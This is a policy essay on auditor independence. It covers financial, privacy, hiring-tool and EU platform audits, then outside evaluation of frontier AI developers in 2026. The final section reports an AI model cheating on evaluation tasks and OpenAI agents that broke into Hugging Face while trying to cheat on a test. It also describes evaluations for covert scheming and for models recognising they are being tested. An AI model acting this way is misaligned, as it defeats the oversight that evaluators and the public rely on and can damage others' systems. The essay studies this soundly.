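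Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same task. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many of their organisations specialise in one subject, such as deception or biological weapons, so a random draw could send a biologist to audit a company's computer security. Random assignment is more promising for audits of hiring tools, because the tests are simpler and more firms can do them.

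### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. A 2012 settlement required the company to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The FTC had to approve and monitor the process, but Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

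PwC assessed Facebook in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time concluded that its privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance". During the period the 2015 report covers, a Cambridge University researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, built a survey app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's systems let the app collect data about their friends as well, for a total of as many as 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew about this in 2015, but most of the public didn't learn the scale of it until March 2018.

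EPIC, a privacy group that had helped bring the original complaint, sued the FTC to obtain the assessments and related letters. It points out that PwC's reports don't mention the secret access to user data that Facebook gave at least 60 device makers. The 2017 report also leaves out Facebook's 2015 decision to close the route through which Kogan's app had collected data about users' friends.

PwC relied on interviews with staff and on observing the controls in operation. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the 2017 opinion, which rests on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC therefore judged Facebook against Facebook's own description of its practices, and it may have done so correctly. Nothing in the published record shows that PwC softened a finding to keep a client, and the audit's narrow scope could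 explain its failure without any leniency. The conflict of interest was real, but the case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment of how payment affects auditors.

The FTC was also at fault. In 2015 and 2017 its staff asked whether PwC had properly considered the companies Facebook had bought. According to EPIC, the staff accepted written reassurances and did not investigate further. The FTC's new settlement with Facebook in 2019 barred future assessors from relying primarily on management's assertions.

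The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for using an inadequate audit to make a system look safe or lawful, much as a company might use a token environmental project to look green. Google, for example, submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Even an accurate result can be used this way. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100 per cent accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, which did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected the images of faces.

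### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, overstated its profits by about $1.5 billion before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. Raji and colleagues report that many people believe Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the reckless accounting. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed soon afterwards.

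Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors rather than the managers now chooses the firm. Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

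*Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of inspectors around the world, describes a typical inspection. Inspectors pick several of a firm's audits, read the working papers, talk to the auditors in person and evaluate the firm's quality controls. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for the opinion, whereas the repeat checks in Gujarat measured the answer again. The method therefore suits AI audits that end in a judgement, provided there are standards for what counts as enough evidence.

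Reasonable evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves their audits. Some foreign governments forbid the PCAOB to inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the groups before inspections began. Nobody assigned countries at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the result would be hard to explain if inspection had no effect.

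Inspection did not solve the problem quickly. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that, between 2005 and 2009, auditors increasingly approved the internal controls of companies whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine internal control audits more closely.

Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the Board's staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025. But the Board produces these figures, which also reflect on its own performance, and the number of faults that inspectors find depends partly on how hard they look. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reports that the Board's chair plans to revamp the inspections. The changes may make future figures hard to compare with past ones.

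### The case for letting companies pay

Defenders of company-commissioned audits can point out that they are common. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes in the United States, ten of them third-party. In six of those ten, including those for financial statements, children's products and organic food, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing-home inspections, a public agency conducts the audits.

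But all six combine company payment with a requirement that the auditor be accredited, and most have detailed standards to test against. If a laboratory passes a dangerous toy, another laboratory may test the same toy and find the fault. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for someone to set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI.

Reputation offers some protection, since an audit is worth little to a company if nobody believes it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, yet false reports were common there. Andersen also had one of the best reputations in accounting when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

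A better argument is that contracted auditors get more access than outsiders, so a company-commissioned audit may currently be the only way to examine some risks. But that access depends on the company's consent, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the company to deny them access to the next model. Evaluators who refuse all payment still face this pressure, but nursing-home inspectors do not, because they have a legal right to enter.

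Auditors with strong public reputations can evidently criticise the companies that hire them severely. In 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its effects on civil rights. According to the German Marshall Fund, her team's final report in 2020 called Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors had asked for, and it was not obliged to.

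### Comparing the remedies

Random assignment most directly counters companies' shopping for a lenient auditor. Some expertise is lost, because an assigned auditor has to learn an unfamiliar company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where that takes a long time. A public body could also draw at random from a short list of auditors qualified for the particular system, which would be less random but would avoid clearly unsuitable matches.

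With pooled funding, an auditor's fee doesn't depend on pleasing the company it audits. The money could come from an industry levy, a regulator or insurers. Brundage and colleagues like the idea of insurers paying, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. But insurers have less reason to look for harms that nobody can claim for, which may include some of the most serious effects of chatbots and feeds. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any one model, but they wanted the field to make progress in moving away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

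Rotating auditors is easier to introduce but probably less effective. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. The evidence from finance is mixed, partly because a new auditor knows less about the company. An auditor who has to leave one client also still needs to please the next. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and they still invented readings.

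Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits, which makes auditors less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. In frontier AI, they would also exclude many of the few people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a company's recent employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. Another common safeguard caps the share of an audit firm's fees that can come from one client, often at 10 or 15 per cent. Auditors of frontier developers could find this cap hard to meet because they may have only a handful of possible clients.

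Published methods and standard contracts let outsiders see what the auditor examined and whether the company narrowed the scope. With them, outsiders would have seen the limits of PwC's work sooner. But they can't show outsiders that an auditor invented evidence, as Gujarat's auditors did when they filed false readings in a standard format.

Making auditors liable for negligent work would give them a financial reason to do it carefully. But an injured person would usually have to show that the auditor fell short of an accepted standard, and AI auditing has few accepted standards. Liability may also encourage auditors to promise less and examine less. Penalties also do little if nobody looks for violations, as in Gujarat, where auditors already risked losing their certification. Almost all of these remedies therefore require someone to check the auditors' work, for example by repeating tests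 or inspecting working papers.

None of them deals with a kind of dependence that is peculiar to AI. Auditors increasingly use AI models in their own work, and an auditor's model may come from the same family as the one under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a formula from reliability engineering to show the effect. If the two systems each miss a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

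p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the company's model and the auditor's model each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), only 4 per cent of faults escape both. This rises to 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 20 per cent at a correlation of 1, where the auditor's model finds no fault that the company's model missed. Nobody has measured the correlation for most real audits. An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays could still have this problem. To reduce it, the auditor would need to use a different model or have people repeat the most important checks.

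## What have the first legally required audits produced?

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws require an independent auditor, but a company with a stake in the result usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The NYC Department of Consumer and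 Worker Protection enforces the law, and its detailed rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect on 5 July 2023.

Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, but vendors have no duties under the law. An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in building, distributing or using the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no significant financial interest in either. In practice, the audit fee does not count as one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

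### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 60 of 500 in another. The selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, so the second group's impact ratio is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. This is well below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule that American employment regulators use as a rough guide. The tool would have had to select 80 people from the second group to reach that threshold. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap in groups of this size, but the ratio does not show what caused it.

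Some tools score every applicant and leave selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. If two groups of 100 people each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 come from the first group and 5 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

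Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratios for combinations can be unstable. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids such unstable ratios but means that the smallest groups often get no result.

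The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating it. Federal law still determines what is unlawful, and under it an employer below 0.8 may be able to justify its method, while one above 0.8 may still be discriminating. The city instead relied on publicity, hoping that applicants would avoid unfair tools and that employers would press vendors for better ones.

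That plan depended on employers publishing, but it also gave them a good reason not to, because a low ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the company. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, quotes someone with experience at a vendor: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight".

### Looking for the audits

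In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports, as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

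Nobody can know how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers that posted no audit broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one is covered, and each decides for itself whether it is. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have withheld a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell compliance from violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

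The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample over-represented companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that ran until November 2024 and took hundreds of hours. It found 44 reports containing 116 audits, some of which vendors had posted themselves. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report the paper cites. Not all such software ranks or rejects people, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

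### What the published audits contain

The results of the two studies seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Most of this disagreement arises because each audit contains many ratios. An audit that covers every category in the city's example has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. An employer can therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios are fine even when a critic is right that the audit found a warning sign.

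Both counts probably make the tools in use look better than they are. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but they calculate the ratios without them. If x applicants are missing, the possible range for one group's true selection rate is:

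selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

In the example where the tool selected 60 of 500 people in a group, another 100 applicants might not have stated their race. If all 100 belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one, the group's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 600, or 10 per cent, and its impact ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If the tool selected all of them, the rate would be 27 per cent and the ratio 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

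Some audits contained little or no information about real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real cases, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not test the hiring tool.

Employers that use the same tool may also share an audit based on their combined data. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue appear to contain some of the same results. Sharing gives the auditor a larger sample, but each employer can set its own cut-off score, so the combined figures may look fair even if one employer's use of the tool is not.

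Vendors and auditors still made strong claims. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

### The auditors' side

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* in the second half of 2023. The auditors had little trouble with the calculations. Getting the data was much harder, because vendors often held the records and had no legal duty to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors, and others encountered non-disclosure agreements.

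Some employers had never recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few argued that they therefore could not be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Some auditors guessed people's race from their names, although the rules forbid this. One auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily choose the rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results".

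The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only prepared companies for an audit, some did the audit, some also advised on fixing the problems, and some certified audits that others had done. A few early audits came from another department of the employer itself, which the rule on independence appears to prohibit. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors or standard-setting bodies to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That is a lot of discretion for a firm the employer is paying, since auditors in Gujarat invented readings even when they had detailed instructions.

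### Who was checking?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarizes the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*. The city relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the right department. The department also checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

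The department might have cleared some of these potential violations on a closer look, but the Comptroller's staff found them in documents the department had already reviewed. The department's employees had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised better complaint handling, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

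The law has changed little since. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirement. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, includes no changes to the audit rules.

Better enforcement by the department could have caught late audits, missing notices and invented demographics. Auditors told Groves that some employers were waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the law, and enforcement might have persuaded some of them to comply. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

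But even perfect enforcement would not have closed the law's largest gaps. The department could not have fined an employer for giving a tool's score exactly as much weight as an interview, because the law exempts that use. It also could not have used this law to stop anyone from using a tool with a ratio of 0.6. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand records. These are flaws in the law's design, and at least one was not accidental, since Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Fixing them would require a broader scope, a duty on vendors to supply data and a public register of audits. Setting a pass mark is harder, because a rigid line at 0.8 would penalize employers for chance results in small groups. Requiring employers to investigate and explain any low ratio would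 avoid that problem.

There is some evidence that employers changed their behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Some auditors said the law had led clients to document their systems and discuss them properly for the first time. It is not known whether any tool became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024, and without version numbers they could not tell whether a different ratio meant that the software had changed. Some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

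### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with scope. The European Commission designates each very large platform and search engine by name, so a company cannot decide for itself that the law does not apply to it.

Every year, each of these companies must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act and any codes of conduct it has joined. The obligations range from handling reports of illegal content to assessing and reducing systemic risks, including those to children. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months. It also cannot charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

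These rules are much stricter than New York's, but the company still chooses its own auditor. Hartmann and colleagues note that scholars worry about "audit capture", in which platforms use their market power to influence the auditors.

An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence on a point, it may decline to give an opinion on it, which auditors call a disclaimer. Any opinion other than positive must come with recommendations. The company then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and propose alternatives. The Commission receives the audits and can use them in its own investigations, for which it has separate inspection powers.

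### The same rule, tested differently

The first round of audits came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four of the reports, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both are "big four" accounting firms. The paper focuses on three rules that depend on how algorithms behave.

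| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed selects content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Stated that YouTube classified minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Left the detection of users' age unexamined |
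| No advertising targeted with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made the controller of the data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

On the first rule, the YouTube audit came closest to testing what the algorithm does, but the public report did not specify how much the recommendations changed. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors established that users had a switch, but not that it had any effect.

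The third row has a similar weakness. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" may be able to reach much the same people by combining innocent-looking interests, which none of the three methods would detect.

KPMG, which audited TikTok, reached negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY, which audited YouTube, gave positive ones despite comparable difficulties. TikTok's worse results may therefore reflect a franker auditor rather than worse behaviour. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it. That is understandable, but it left one of the public's main worries about TikTok out of the audit.

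Solarova and colleagues blame the lack of standard measures for judging algorithms and the use of audit methods designed for systems that rarely change. The firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts. Its techniques include inspecting documents and code, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These techniques suit a payment-approval system, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. They suit a feed less well, because it keeps learning from its users and companies constantly adjust it.

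Documents can also be wrong about the system they describe. An earlier study that the paper cites found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offered explanations would have missed this error.

This evidence supports only limited blame for the auditors. Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. They looked at only three of the many rules, and they specialize in the kind of audit they recommend. They also criticize the reports on Facebook and Instagram for being nearly identical, but this may be partly because one company runs both.

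Much of the inconsistency comes from the law. The Act bans profiling-based advertising when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, but does not define that certainty. For the same rule, EY could therefore accept users' stated ages on Facebook and rely on YouTube's own classification of its users. The Commission's detailed audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave the rest to professional judgement. Auditors need some freedom, because a fixed test would soon go out of date and would suit some platforms better than others, but their opinions cannot be compared if they measure different things.

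### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add simulated accounts, which journalists and academics already use, to their methods. In their example, an auditor tests whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. The auditor creates two sets of accounts that differ only in age and have the same mix of interests, such as gaming or fitness. One set is aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account first watches videos on its topic to build up a history, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days while the auditor records the advertisements. The researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors if the minors' accounts do not see significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests than the adults' accounts do.

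This would test the system's behaviour over weeks, and an auditor could run the same test on every platform. But the result would not be enough to support the proposed conclusion. With few accounts, a real difference may not reach statistical significance, and the auditor would then accuse a platform that was obeying the law. A platform that profiled minors somewhat less than adults could pass, although the law bans all such profiling of minors. And a gaming advertisement next to a gaming video may have been chosen because of the video rather than the viewer.

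A better test would compare minors with other minors. The auditor could give two sets of accounts registered to 15-year-olds different histories, then play the same videos on both. Advertisements that still differed according to the histories would be good evidence of profiling. Neither comparison would work on Facebook or Instagram as EY described them, because Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors. There the auditor would have to test whether Meta recognizes minors who lie about their age.

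Solarova and colleagues concede that simulated audits are technically demanding, that scripted accounts behave unlike real people, and that researchers often cannot replicate the results. They see the method as an addition to conventional audits, which can examine staffing, security and internal decisions that fake accounts cannot reveal. They also rate it as highly independent, but this is true only when outsiders run it. If Google paid EY to run the simulation, the conflict of interest would remain.

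### Did the platforms change?

One round of reports cannot show whether audits change systems. Meta did make a real change when it stopped advertising to minors, but it had already done so when EY described the change, so the ban in the Act is a likelier cause than the audit. Better evidence would come from following individual negative findings, comparing what KPMG recommended to TikTok with what TikTok promised within the month and what the next auditor found. A researcher can try this for TikTok because the Act requires companies to publish these documents, but not for a New York employer that has replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

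## How are the leading AI developers audited in 2026?

Outsiders who examine frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the inside mostly do so under contract. The developer decides whom to let in, what they may see and how much they may publish. Some laws passed in 2026 will require audits of these companies, but most of what outsiders have learned inside them so far came from voluntary agreements. Under these agreements, they test models before release, review the company's own risk reports and, since autumn 2026, work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

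### Tests before release

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long, unsupervised tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR began to measure the difficulty of the software tasks the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary.

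Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, assessed the same model for sabotage and strategic deception and compared it with pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models is insufficient because companies use models internally long before releasing them, the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

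The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly supports Apollo. The OpenAI agents that carried it out in July 2026 ran on several models, including one that OpenAI used only internally and that a test of released products would have missed. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks earlier, METR had reported that this model was unusually willing to cheat. The pre-release test had therefore picked up a relevant warning, though testing one agent at a time would not show what hundreds might do together.

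### Reviews of company risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. These reviews are closer to audits than release tests are, because the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

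METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so, though the lack of public reports is weak evidence about what happens inside a company. METR published one review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

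METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, which was too late to have much influence on how Anthropic used those models.

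METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might pursue aims their developers did not intend. The companies could approve which confidential details METR disclosed. METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

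### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would examine training as well as finished models, check that the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September.

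Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

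The table compares the five arrangements. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and METR** | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
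| **OpenAI and Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| **OpenAI and METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI may redact confidential details and request a delay |
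| **OpenAI and Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
| **OpenAI and Goodfire** | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

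Anthropic promises broader access than OpenAI does. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves which Transluce staff may take part. Apollo's team may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

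Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, a conclusion the published terms support for this first phase.

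Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports but also gives OpenAI some control over what a worried employee can get published.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, since an internal model took part in the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them even if the public never sees them. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused.

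*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. However, redactions can remove much of their content. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

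METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, which they can't check. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, according to NPR, the assessment raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and prompted calls for regulation.

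The evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of the models it tests. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic does pay a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

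Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, because its main readers are the OpenAI researchers whose models it examines. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its findings shouldn't count for much as an independent check on OpenAI.

### A standard for evaluators' working conditions

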